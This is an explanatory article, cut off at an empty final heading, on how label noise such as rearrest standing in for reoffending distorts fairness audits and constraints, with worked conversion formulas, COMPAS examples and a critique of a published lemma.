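# How label noise distorts fairness metrics and can turn fairness constraints against their purpose

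## Labels, label errors and the fairness measures that rely on them

Label noise is any difference between the outcome a dataset records for a person, called the label, and the actual outcome it stands for. An arrest record stands for a crime and a diagnosis for a disease, and either can be wrong. Such errors matter in algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated predictions treat different groups of people. Developers use the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes such as high and low risk, and auditors use the same labels to check whether the classifier makes more mistakes about one group than about another. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, the errors affect both the predictions and the audit. They also affect a common remedy, training the classifier under a constraint that keeps some error rate nearly equal across groups. Depending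 on the errors, a constraint applied to wrong labels can leave people worse off than no constraint, or it can undo some of the damage the labels caused.

A US judge setting conditions for pretrial release may consult the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age, pending charges and earlier convictions. The points for each fact reflect how strongly it is associated with a particular outcome. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) defines one such outcome, "new criminal activity", as an arrest for an offence that could bring jail or prison. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which publishes guidance on the tool, more plainly calls this outcome "new criminal arrest". California's statute SB 36, quoted in Sacramento County Probation (2022), refers to committing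 an offence rather than being arrested for one. It defines validating a risk tool as measuring how well the tool assesses the danger from "the commission of a new criminal offense", along with any bias by gender, race or ethnicity.

In criminal risk prediction, the true label is the outcome one wants to predict, reoffending, and the observed label is the outcome in the data, rearrest. The two differ when someone reoffends without being arrested, or when police arrest someone who has not reoffended. Nobody has the true labels. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) attributes the problem to the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy, and quotes the researchers Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, who think it is difficult and perhaps impossible to estimate the risk of true offending directly.

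How often the two labels differ depends on the police as well as on the offender. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, while black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 states reported between 2007 and 2016. Within a state, police arrested white and black offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault, largely because arrest rates were lower in jurisdictions with a larger share of black offenders. So even within one country, one cannot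 assume in advance which group has the less accurate arrest records.

### Kinds of label noise

Let γ(x, a, y) be the probability that the observed label is wrong for a person with features x, in group a, whose true label is y. The kinds of label noise differ in which of these inputs γ depends on.

- Uniform noise: γ is the same number for everyone. A clerk who ticks the wrong box on one form in fifty, whoever the form concerns, produces it.
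- Class-dependent noise: γ depends only on the true label. A medical test might miss one infection in ten but raise a false alarm for only one healthy person in a hundred.
- Group-dependent noise: γ depends on the group, and possibly on the true label too, but on nothing else about the person. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give the example of a disease that doctors diagnose less reliably in women.
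- Instance-dependent noise: γ varies with the person's features. Arrest data are like this, since the chance of arrest changes with the type of offence and the place.
- One-sided noise: γ is zero for one of the two true labels. If burglars sometimes escape arrest but police never arrest an innocent person, every error turns a true positive into a recorded negative.

One-sidedness concerns the direction of the errors, so it can occur with any of the other patterns. For instance, in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) flip positive labels to negative only in the disadvantaged group, so their noise is both one-sided and group-dependent. Group-dependent noise is by far the easiest of the realistic patterns to analyse, because two error rates per group describe it completely, but real arrests fit it poorly.

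### The measures, from one table of counts

Suppose a classifier predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people, and assume for now that the labels are correct. "Positive" means reoffending. Each group's confusion matrix compares predictions with labels by counting true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

| | Group 1, reoffended | Group 1, did not | Group 2, reoffended | Group 2, did not |
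|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 40 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Predicted negative | 10 | 40 | 4 | 64 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate: share of positives predicted positive | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate: share of negatives predicted positive | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value: share of positive predictions that are right | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |
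| Share of negative predictions that are wrong | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 = 6% |
| Rate of positive predictions | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |

Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group, and equalised odds also requires the same false positive rate. This classifier satisfies both. It fails demographic parity, because the rate of positive predictions differs between groups by 18 percentage points, and predictive parity, because the positive predictive value differs by 30 points.

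A score is calibrated by group, in the sense used here, when people with the same score have the same chance of a positive label whichever group they belong to. A yes-or-no prediction is a score with only two values, so we can check its calibration from the table. The predictions are not calibrated by group, because a "high" means an 80% chance of reoffending in Group 1 and 50% in Group 2, and a "low" means 20% in Group 1 and 6% in Group 2. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that, for a finer score, calibration does not guarantee equal positive predictive values once someone sets a cut-off, because the groups' scores may be distributed differently above it.

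The verdicts conflict because half of Group 1 reoffends but only a fifth of Group 2 does. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive values. This conflict was central to the best-known dispute in the field. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool, by comparing its scores for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with new charges against them over the following two years. It found a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. Critics of the analysis, including the tool's maker, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity and calibration. Both sides counted recorded rearrests or charges as reoffending. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova later tested that assumption on the same records.

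### How developers impose a constraint

A constrained classifier is the solution to a problem of this form:

minimise P(f(X) ≠ Y) subject to |F₁(f) − F₂(f)| ≤ δ

Here f is the classifier, X the features, Y the label, F₁ and F₂ the chosen rate in each group (say, the true positive rate), and δ the tolerance, the largest gap between F₁ and F₂ that the developer will accept. An unconstrained classifier minimises error alone. In practice, Y is the observed label in both the error and the constraint.

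*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents one way to solve the problem during training, known as the reductions method, which turns it into a series of ordinary training runs. The algorithm sets a penalty for each breach of the constraint. With the penalties fixed, every training example has one loss for a positive prediction and another for a negative one, and a standard learner that accepts weighted examples looks for the classifier with the lowest total loss. The algorithm then shifts the penalties towards the constraints that this classifier breaks and retrains, repeating this until no change of classifier or penalties would gain more than a set amount. The final classifier is a random mix of the classifiers from all the rounds. Developers who want a single fixed rule can instead try a grid of penalties and pick one result.

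The method needs each person's group during training but not afterwards, so it can produce a group-blind classifier, which applies the same rule to everyone. It is also easy to use, because the software library Fairlearn includes it and, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) explains, the underlying learner does not need information about the constraint. The method cannot enforce calibration or predictive parity, because these measures sort people by the classifier's own predictions, which change from round to round.

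The other way is to leave training alone and adjust the decisions afterwards. Hardt, Price and Srebro take a finished score and choose a separate cut-off for each group. One cut-off per group is enough for equal opportunity, but equalised odds may need more, because the groups' curves of true against false positive rates may never cross at a useful point. The rule then has to decide at random for people whose scores fall between two cut-offs, and the group that the score predicts best ends up with accuracy no better than the worst-predicted group's. Using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical lender would keep 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single cut-off for everyone, 92.8% with equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalised odds and 69.8% with demographic parity. Separate cut-offs are not group-blind, because the rule needs to know a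 person's group at the moment of prediction.

Demographic parity uses only predictions and group membership, so an auditor can compute it correctly even if the labels are wrong. Label noise affects it only by changing what the classifier learns. The other measures all use the label directly, either to choose whom to count (for example, people labeled positive) or to decide whether a prediction was right.

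The costs that Agarwal and colleagues derive show the same difference. For demographic parity, the fairness adjustment to a person's cost depends only on the group. For equalised odds, it depends on both the group and the recorded label, so a reoffender whom police never caught receives the adjustment meant for that group's non-offenders. Under either constraint, the ordinary error term still rewards agreement with the recorded label.

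Hardt and colleagues cite as an advantage of equalised odds that a perfect predictor always satisfies it, whereas demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. When labels are noisy, this advantage becomes a weakness. A classifier that reproduced every rearrest exactly would have a measured true positive rate of 100% and a measured false positive rate of zero in both groups. It would satisfy equalised odds while repeating every disparity in policing. Hardt and colleagues do warn in their conclusion that the measurement of the target may itself be unreliable or biased.

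### Three meanings of "more biased"

When writers say that label noise makes a classifier "more biased" or "less fair", they may mean any of three harms. First, the gap between groups measured with observed labels can differ from the true gap, which uses true labels, so people misjudge a classifier that may be no worse than before. Second, the classifier can become less accurate for some group. Third, the true gap between the groups can grow. These harms don't always occur together, as a small example by Wang and colleagues shows.

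Wang and colleagues use a clean group of 400 people, all with correct labels, and a noisy group of 600, where a quarter of the labels are wrong in each direction. The classifier sees two yes-or-no features and must be group-blind. They give the counts for the classifier that best fits the observed labels under equal opportunity, and mention the unconstrained alternative in a note. Working through both gives the following results.

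| | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Measured true positive rate, clean / noisy group | 100% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| True positive rate on true labels, clean / noisy group | 100% / 67% | 50% / 67% |
| Accuracy on true labels, clean / noisy group | 100% / 83% | 50% / 83% |

The constrained classifier appears perfectly fair because the measured gap is zero, but the true gap is 17 points. That is down from 33 points, but the gap has also changed direction, and the classifier now serves the clean group worse. Accuracy for the clean group has halved, while neither row of true results shows any change for the noisy group. Wang and colleagues introduce the example with the warning that a constraint might make everyone worse off, and their abstract describes accuracy and fairness falling together. In this example, however, only the clean group is worse off, and anyone who looked only at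 the size of the true gap would report an improvement.

### The benchmark datasets

Most experiments on label noise use a few public datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found Adult in 118, COMPAS in 81, German Credit in 35 and Law School in 17.

- Adult: 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey; the label is an income above $50,000, and people tend to under-report income in such surveys.
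- COMPAS: the Broward County defendants whose scores ProPublica collected; the label is a new jail booking for an offence within two years.
- German Credit: borrowers from a bank in southern Germany in 1973–1975; the label is whether they paid every instalment on time.
- Law School: 20,649 black and white students, in Agarwal and colleagues' version, from a national study of bar examinations; the label is whether they eventually passed.

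In the typical experiment, researchers take the recorded labels as true, flip some of them, train on the altered labels and test on the originals. With COMPAS, the original labels are already noisy because they record rearrest rather than reoffending. A classifier with equal true positive rates on these labels is therefore fair only in what Fabris and colleagues call an "observed space". A processing mistake also left too many recidivists in ProPublica's two-year data, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found. When an experiment on COMPAS reports a "true" gap, it is the gap measured on the file's labels before the researchers changed any.

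## How label errors change measured error rates

When label noise is group-dependent, two numbers per group are enough to convert a classifier's true error rates into the rates an auditor would measure. The calculation is short but easy to apply in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues made this mistake in a lemma that supports two of their theorems, so their conclusions need checking against the correct formulas.

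### The conversion

Take the people in one group who carry a positive label. Let a be the share of them who are truly negative. Under group-dependent noise, errors fall at random among people with the same true label, so they have nothing to do with what the classifier predicts. The classifier therefore flags the truly positive people in this set at its usual true positive rate (TPR), and the truly negative ones at its usual false positive rate (FPR). Now take the people who carry a negative label, and let b be the share of them who are truly positive. The same reasoning gives both measured rates:

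measured TPR = (1 − a) × TPR + a × FPR

measured FPR = (1 − b) × FPR + b × TPR

Each measured rate is a weighted average of the two true rates. For any classifier that does better than chance, the measured TPR is therefore too low and the measured FPR too high, unless a or b is zero. Subtracting one line from the other gives

measured TPR − measured FPR = (1 − a − b) × (TPR − FPR)

The difference between the two rates shows how well the classifier separates positives from negatives, and label noise shrinks it. If a + b reached 1, the labels would carry no information, so researchers assume that a + b is below 1.

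The derivation also assumes that the auditor tests the classifier on people who were not in its training data. A model that has memorised its training labels, including the wrong ones, makes predictions that depend on the label errors.

These formulas came from outside fairness research. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) wrote them down in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* while working on detectors that must tell neutrons from gamma rays. Nuclear fission emits both, so physicists cannot collect a pure sample of neutron pulses to train on. Later papers usually cite the shorter conference version, by Scott, Blanchard and Handy. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) restated the conversion and gave its inverse in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. A fairness auditor applies the conversion to each group separately, as Sharma and Deshpande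 (2024) do for several models of biased data in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*

### A false gap and a hidden gap

Suppose Groups A and B each have 100 people, half of them truly positive, and a classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both. Group A's labels are all correct. In Group B, 30% of the true positives are labeled negative and 30% of the true negatives are labeled positive.

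Of the 50 people in Group B who are truly positive, 35 keep a positive label and 15 get a negative one. Of the 50 who are truly negative, 15 get a positive label. So 50 people have a positive label, 15 of them wrongly, and a is 0.3. Among these 50, the classifier flags 28 of the 35 who are truly positive and 3 of the 15 who are truly negative, or 31 in total, so the measured TPR is 62%. Among the 50 people with a negative label, it flags 12 of the 15 who are truly positive and 7 of the 35 who are truly negative, or 19 in total, so the measured FPR is 38%. An auditor comparing the groups would find a gap of 18 percentage points in each rate, although the classifier satisfies equalised odds exactly on the true labels.

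The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Solving the two equations for the true rates gives

TPR = [(1 − b) × measured TPR − a × measured FPR] / (1 − a − b)

FPR = [(1 − a) × measured FPR − b × measured TPR] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose another classifier has a measured TPR of 62% and a measured FPR of 38% in both groups, and so passes an audit for equalised odds. In Group A these are the true rates. In Group B the true TPR is (0.7 × 0.62 − 0.3 × 0.38) / 0.4, which is 80%, and the true FPR is 20%. The audit has missed a gap of 18 percentage points in each rate. The group with noisy labels gets the better predictions, because a classifier has to be more accurate on that group to get the same measured rates.

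An auditor who knew a and b could use the inverse formulas to remove the distortion, but the result is very sensitive to both values. The table shows what the true rates would be for a group with measured rates of 62% and 38% and half its labels positive, if the labels were wrong equally often in both directions.

| Assumed share of labels that are wrong | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 35% | 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
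| Implied TPR | 62% | 65% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Implied FPR | 38% | 35% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

A mediocre classifier evaluated on accurate labels can produce the same measurements as a perfect classifier evaluated on noisy ones. Correcting for label noise also amplifies sampling error. At 30% noise, an error of one point in the measured TPR moves the corrected TPR by 1.75 points.

Blanchard and colleagues show that one can recover a and b from noisy data only with a further assumption, roughly that some people's features mark them as almost certainly positive and other people's as almost certainly negative. That may be reasonable in particle physics, but it is a strong assumption for criminal records. Fogliato and colleagues tried two published estimators on the COMPAS data, assuming that police never arrest an innocent person and miss a fixed share of each race's reoffenders. One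 estimator, which assumes that the features fully determine who reoffends, put the missed share at about 55% for white defendants and 43% for black defendants. The other, which assumes only that reoffending is certain for some combination of features, gave 12–18% and 7–12%, depending on the model. Estimates this far apart are a weak basis for correcting an audit, and Fogliato and colleagues attribute them to assumptions that are unlikely to hold and to models that predict poorly.

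### Why the base rate matters

Most papers describe noise by its flip rates instead of by a and b. Let e₊ be the share of true positives who get a negative label, and e₋ the share of true negatives who get a positive one. If π is the group's base rate, the share of its members who are truly positive, then the share with a positive label is

π′ = (1 − e₊) × π + e₋ × (1 − π)

and Menon and colleagues give the conversion

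a = e₋ × (1 − π) / π′ and b = e₊ × π / (1 − π′)

So a and b depend on the base rate as well as the flip rates, and two groups with the same flip rates can have quite different measured error rates. The classifier in the earlier table of counts had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, but half of Group 1 reoffended and only a fifth of Group 2. Suppose 20% of reoffenders and 20% of the others are now mislabeled in each group. Group 1's measured TPR is then 68% and its measured FPR is 32%. In Group 2, 4 of the 20 reoffenders lose their positive label and 16 of the 80 others gain one, so half of the 32 positive labels are false. Group 2's measured TPR is therefore 50% and its measured FPR is 24%. The measured TPRs differ by 18 points, even though the flip rates and the classifier's true error rates are the same in both groups. When few people are truly positive, even a modest flip rate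 among the many negatives can make a large share of the positive labels false.

Positive predictive value (PPV) behaves differently, because it sorts people by the classifier's predictions instead of by their labels. The flip rates then apply directly:

measured PPV = (1 − e₊) × PPV + e₋ × (1 − PPV)

If two groups have the same flip rates and the same true PPV, they also have the same measured PPV, even if their base rates differ. An audit for predictive parity is therefore reliable when noise is the same in both groups, but an audit for equalised odds may not be.

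Some comparisons within a single group survive noise of this kind. The balanced error is the average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of positives that the classifier misses, or 1 − TPR). Menon and colleagues prove that

measured balanced error = (1 − a − b) × balanced error + (a + b) / 2

so whichever classifier has the lowest balanced error on the observed labels also has the lowest on the true ones. They show that this is essentially the only combination of the two error rates with this property under arbitrary noise. A similar formula holds for the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative: noise pulls it towards 50% without changing which score comes out best.

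This helps a developer choose between models for one group, but it does not help an auditor compare two groups, because a and b may differ between them. If the measured AUC is 70% for both groups, and a + b is zero in one and 0.2 in the other, the true AUCs are 70% and 75%. Fogliato and colleagues note that the maker of COMPAS answered ProPublica partly by pointing to equal AUCs for black and white defendants, a property it called "accuracy equity". Equal AUCs for predicting rearrest would mean equal AUCs for predicting reoffending only if a + b were the same for both races.

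### Errors in one direction

One-sided noise leaves one of the two error rates unchanged, and the direction of the label errors determines which one. The table compares three kinds of noise, again using Group B, with 50 true positives and 50 true negatives.

| | True labels | 30% wrong in each direction | 30% of positives labeled negative | 30% of negatives labeled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
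| TPR | 80% | 62% | 80% | 66% |
| FPR | 20% | 38% | 34% | 20% |
| PPV | 80% | 62% | 56% | 86% |

The third column of figures shows the case where police miss some reoffenders but never arrest an innocent person. The 35 people with a positive label all reoffended and are a random sample of the 50 reoffenders, so the classifier flags 80% of them, as before. Among the 65 people with a negative label, the classifier flags 10 of the 50 who did not reoffend and 12 of the 15 reoffenders the police missed, and an auditor counts all 22 as false positives. Counting those 12 correct predictions as errors also lowers the measured PPV from 40 out of 50 to 28 out of 50.

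Fogliato and colleagues prove the general result in their Corollary B.0.1. When a fixed share γ of true positives get a negative label and there are no other errors, the false negative rate does not change (so neither does the TPR), and the measured PPV is 1 − γ times the true one. The true FPR is

FPR = (measured FPR − b × TPR) / (1 − b)

which is the second conversion formula solved for the FPR.

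If police miss more of one group's reoffenders, and miss them at random, that group's measured FPR is too high and its measured PPV is too low, but comparing TPRs between groups remains valid. Sharma and Deshpande apply this to training, using a model in which some of the disadvantaged group's positives are labeled negative and some of its members are left out of the data at random given their true label. In this model, a classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data exactly when it does so on the original data.

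The noise distorts measured calibration because it multiplies the rate of positive labels by 1 − γ at every score. If 56% of people with a score of 8 are rearrested in each group, but police catch every reoffender in Group A and miss 30% in Group B, the true rates of reoffending at that score are 56% in Group A and 80% in Group B. The score looks calibrated by group but seriously understates the risk in Group B.

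The last column shows the opposite case, in which some true negatives get a positive label. A clinic that sometimes diagnoses a disease in healthy patients but never misses a sick one would produce such data. The people with a negative label are a random sample of the true negatives, so the measured FPR stays correct, while the measured TPR falls to 66%. The measured PPV rises because some of the classifier's mistakes match mistakes in the labels. Blanchard and colleagues show that the measured FPR is correct only if nobody with a negative label is truly positive or the classifier is no better than random guessing.

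All of these results assume that label errors are random among people with the same true label. If police are more likely to catch reoffenders with long records, and the classifier also gives people with long records high scores, then the reoffenders who escape arrest have lower scores on average than those who are arrested, and the measured TPR is too high. For this kind of noise, Fogliato and colleagues can only bound the true rates.

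The problem is worst when the decision itself determines whether anyone learns the true label. A lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, and has to guess for everyone else. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) works out what happens to the TPR when labels are correct after a positive decision and possibly wrong after a negative one:

measured TPR = κ × TPR

where κ is the number of true positives in the group divided by the number of positive labels. Say 50 applicants would repay and the lender approves 40 of them, a TPR of 80%. If it assumes that everyone it refused would have defaulted, there are only 40 positive labels, all belonging to people it approved. Then κ is 1.25 and the measured TPR is 100%. This noise is one-sided, and it hides only true positives, just like the missed arrests. But the hidden positives are precisely the people the lender got wrong,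 so the TPR no longer survives. If the lender's guesses are worse for one group than for another, κ differs between them and so does the distortion.

### A lemma that runs the conversion backwards

Wang and colleagues work with group-dependent noise and the flip rates e₊ and e₋. Their Lemma 1 states, for each group:

TPR = (1 − e₊) × measured TPR + e₊ × measured FPR

FPR = e₋ × measured TPR + (1 − e₋) × measured FPR

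They present it as extending Menon and colleagues' result to several groups. It has the same form, but with the true and measured rates swapped.

The proof by Wang and colleagues goes wrong at one step. They correctly divide the true positives into those with a positive label and those with a negative label. They then assume that, among people with the same observed label, the prediction doesn't depend on the true label, because the classifier learned only from noisy labels. But a classifier makes its predictions from features, and true positives have different features from true negatives even when their observed labels match. The lemma requires the classifier to flag true positives and true negatives with a positive label at the same rate. In Group B, where 30% of labels are wrong in each direction, it flags 80% of those true positives and 20% of those true negatives.

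Group-dependent noise implies that, once the true label is known, the observed label adds no information about the prediction. This differs from the lemma's independence condition, which would hold for a model that reproduced the observed labels exactly, such as one that had memorised its training data. The lemma's condition does not hold in general for predictions about new people.

The errors are large in the examples above, and also in the small example by Wang and colleagues described earlier (their Example 2).

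| TPR / FPR | Measured | According to Lemma 1 | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, 30% wrong in each direction | 62% / 38% | 55% / 45% | 80% / 20% |
| Group B, 30% of positives labeled negative | 80% / 34% | 66% / 34% | 80% / 20% |
| Example 2, noisy group | 50% / 17% | 42% / 25% | 67% / 0% |

In the first row, the lemma changes the TPR from 62% to 54.8%, but the correct value is 80%. The lemma effectively adds the noise a second time instead of removing it. Its result in the second row contradicts Corollary B.0.1, under which the TPR stays at 80%. In Example 2, its result contradicts Wang and colleagues' own count of the true TPR, which the correct inverse formulas reproduce exactly.

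Another reason the lemma must be wrong is that it implies the true difference between TPR and FPR is smaller than the measured one, which would mean that random label errors make a classifier look better than it is.

Theorems 2 and 3 both rest on the lemma. According to Theorem 2, if the flip rates are the same in every group, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds on the observed labels also has equal true TPRs. This is correct if the groups also have the same base rate, because a and b are then the same too. Otherwise, the true TPRs can differ widely. If Groups 1 and 2 again have base rates of 50% and 20%, with 20% of labels wrong in each direction, a classifier with a measured TPR of 50% and a measured FPR of 24% in both groups has a true TPR of 59% in Group 1 and 80% in Group 2.

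Theorem 3 concerns unequal noise. For a classifier that satisfies equalised odds on the observed labels, it puts the true gap in TPR at

(measured TPR − measured FPR) × the difference between the groups in e₊

and the true gap in FPR at the same expression with e₋. In the hidden-gap example, where both groups measured 62% and 38%, this gives 24 points × 0.3, or about 7 points. The true gap is 18. The lemma also gets the direction wrong, since it has the noisy group doing worse when that group in fact does better. Example 2, where the constraint is on TPR alone, points the same way as the correct formulas, since the noisy group ends up with the higher true TPR.

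With one-sided noise the theorem puts the gap in the wrong measure. Suppose both groups measure 80% and 34%, and 30% of Group B's positives carry negative labels. Theorem 3 predicts a gap of 14 points in TPR and none in FPR. In reality the TPRs are equal and the FPRs differ by 14 points. (The sizes match only because half of Group B is truly positive.)

The inverse formulas give a corrected version of the theorem. If a classifier satisfies equalised odds on the observed labels, then

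true gap in TPR = (measured TPR − measured FPR) × the difference between the groups in a / (1 − a − b)

true gap in FPR = (measured TPR − measured FPR) × the difference between the groups in b / (1 − a − b)

The main warning in Wang and colleagues' paper therefore stands, that when noise differs between groups, a classifier that looks fair on the observed labels will generally violate equalised odds on the true ones. Their remark that, for given noise, the violation is larger the better the classifier fits the noisy labels also stands. The theorem's account of the gap's size and of which rate it affects does not hold, and neither does the direction that the lemma implies.

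Under Theorem 3, equalised odds on the true labels is also impossible whenever both flip rates differ between groups, unless the classifier is random on the noisy labels. The word "generally" is needed because this result has exceptions. For example, in a group of 200 people, 80 of whom are truly positive, 45 of the positives might be labelled negative and 15 of the 120 negatives labelled positive. The flip rates are then 56% and 12.5%, compared with 30% and 30% in Group B, but a and b are both 0.3, as in Group B. A classifier with equal measured rates in these two groups therefore has equal true rates too. Such exceptions require different base rates, because when the base rates are equal, any difference in the flip rates breaks equalised odds for a classifier that does better than chance.

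The lemma appears in the version of the paper published at the 2021 FAccT conference, and a search of arXiv turned up no correction. Besides the two theorems, it affects one of the training methods that Wang and colleagues propose, which uses the lemma's formulas as its fairness constraints. The inverse formulas in Menon and colleagues are a better starting point for correcting an audit or a constraint for group-dependent noise.

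## Proofs that a constraint can pass one group's label errors to another

The conversion formulas apply to a finished classifier. During training, wrong labels in one group can change decisions about both groups. A fairness constraint can cause this even when each group has its own cut-off, because it makes the best cut-off for one group depend on the other group's cut-off.

### How a constraint links two cut-offs

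Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, model a firm, such as a lender, that accepts or rejects people from two groups on the basis of a single score. Let γ(x) be the share of people with score x who are truly qualified, which rises with x. The firm gains u₊ from each qualified person it accepts and loses u₋ on each unqualified one, so accepting people with score x pays off on average when

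γ(x) ≥ c, where c = u₋ / (u₊ + u₋)

Without a constraint, the firm looks for the score at which γ reaches c in each group separately.

Now suppose earlier decision makers recognised only a share β of Group B's qualified people and recorded the rest as unqualified. The data show βγ(x) instead of γ(x) at every score, so the firm sets B's cut-off too high. Group A's cut-off stays the same because its calculation hasn't changed. This is Liao and Naghizadeh's Lemma 2.

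Demographic parity removes that separation. The firm must accept the same share of each group, so the two cut-offs can only rise or fall together. Liao and Naghizadeh show that the best pair satisfies

w × γA + (1 − w) × γB = c

where w is A's share of the population, and γA and γB are the shares qualified among people exactly at each group's cut-off. If the labels replace γB with βγB, the left side is too small at the old cut-offs. The firm has to raise both, and it now rejects people in Group A because someone misjudged people in Group B.

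Suppose a lender serves two equally large groups, A and B. In both groups, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a person's score is their percentage chance of repaying. The lender gains as much from a good loan as it loses on a bad one, so c is one half and the right cut-off is 50 for everyone. Suppose also that 30% of B's good borrowers appear in the data as defaulters. Solving the lender's problem under each constraint gives the following results, all measured on true labels.

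| Labels and constraint | Cut-off, A / B | TPR, A / B | FPR, A / B | Accuracy, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 50 / 50 | 75% / 75% | 25% / 25% | 75% / 75% |
| Noisy, no constraint | 50 / 71 | 75% / 49% | 25% / 8% | 75% / 70% |
| Noisy, demographic parity or equal opportunity | 59 / 59 | 65% / 65% | 17% / 17% | 74% / 74% |
| Noisy, equal FPR | 54 / 67 | 71% / 56% | 21% / 11% | 75% / 72% |

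Compared with no constraint, each constraint raises A's cut-off and lowers B's. This shifts part of the harm from the errors in B's labels to Group A, and B gets back some of the loans it would have lost. The overall effect here is good. Under demographic parity, the true gap in TPR disappears and accuracy across both groups rises from about 73% to 74%. But 10% of Group A's good borrowers lose a loan they would otherwise have had, even though their own records are correct.

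The effect also depends on the sizes of the groups. If B made up only a tenth of the applicants, the shared cut-off under demographic parity would be 52, so the change would barely affect A and B would get nearly all of its loans back. Liao and Naghizadeh conclude that an unconstrained firm has little reason to pay for better labels in a small group, whereas a constrained firm makes worse decisions about both groups until it does, because the constraint links them.

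### When a group-blind classifier has nothing left to use

A group-blind classifier fits one rule to everybody's labels, so one group's label errors can affect predictions for the other even without a fairness constraint. Adding a constraint can make this much worse. Theorem 1 in Wang and colleagues concerns two groups with identical features and true labels. One group's labels are all correct, while in the other a share e of them is wrong in each direction. According to the theorem, if the classifier has equal measured TPRs in the two groups, it must be uninformative, flagging truly positive and truly negative cases at the same rate.

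The printed proof relies on the same false independence step as Lemma 1. The theorem is nevertheless true, and the correct conversion proves it quickly:

1. Wang and colleagues define a classifier as a function of the features alone, so it is group-blind. Applied to two identical groups, it has the same true TPR and the same true FPR in both.
2. In the clean group, the measured TPR is the true TPR. In the noisy group it is (1 − a) × TPR + a × FPR, where a is the share of positive labels that are wrong.
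3. Setting the two equal gives a × (TPR − FPR) = 0.
4. Some true negatives in the noisy group have positive labels, so a is above zero. Therefore TPR = FPR.

The only remaining classifiers flag everyone, flag no one, or pick people at random without using the features. If half of each group is truly positive, they all have 50% accuracy.

This proof requires only that some true negatives carry positive labels; the errors need not be symmetric. If the only errors are positives recorded as negatives, a is zero and every group-blind classifier meets the constraint. Under a constraint on FPR, the classifier becomes uninformative whenever some true positives carry negative labels, by the same argument with b in place of a. Demographic parity does not cause this problem with either kind of error, because any group-blind classifier flags the same share of two identical groups.

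A tolerance helps only a little. If the developer accepts a measured gap of up to δ, step 3 becomes

|TPR − FPR| ≤ δ / a

With 30% of labels wrong in each direction and half the group truly positive, a is 0.3, so a tolerance of 2 percentage points allows a difference of less than 7 points between TPR and FPR. Real groups are never identical, and a group-blind classifier can use differences in their features to treat them somewhat differently. The theorem describes an extreme case, but a developer cannot rule out that their own case is close to it.

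Separate rules for each group avoid this collapse. Suppose the lender from the earlier example has labels for Group B that are wrong 30% of the time in each direction. If it must use one cut-off for everyone and satisfy equal opportunity on the observed labels, it can only accept everybody or nobody. With separate cut-offs, the best choice is 55 for A and 40 for B. The measured TPR is then 70% in both groups, and accuracy is 75% for A and 74% for B, almost as good as with correct labels.

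With separate cut-offs, the true TPR is still unequal, at 70% in Group A and 84% in Group B. Without a constraint, the lender would have kept both cut-offs at 50, because symmetric errors do not move the score at which half the labels are positive. Its decisions would have been more accurate, and the true TPRs would have been equal. The constraint removed a difference that existed only in the labels, and in doing so created a real 14-point gap that disadvantages Group A, the group with clean labels.

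Equalised odds is harder to satisfy. In the noisy group, the measured TPR and FPR can differ by at most 1 − a − b, even if the classifier is perfect. The clean group has to match both rates, so its true TPR and FPR can differ by at most the same amount. In the lender's case the limit is 40 percentage points, however well the score predicts repayment in Group A, and separate cut-offs do not raise it.

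Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, describe a case in which some of Group B's positives are labelled negative. Equalised odds then rules out using a perfect classifier on Group A, while equal opportunity still permits it. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) makes a similar point about noisy labels in both groups. If the noise rates differ, the most accurate classifier fails equalised odds on those labels, so training under that constraint cannot find it.

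### Two examples, recomputed

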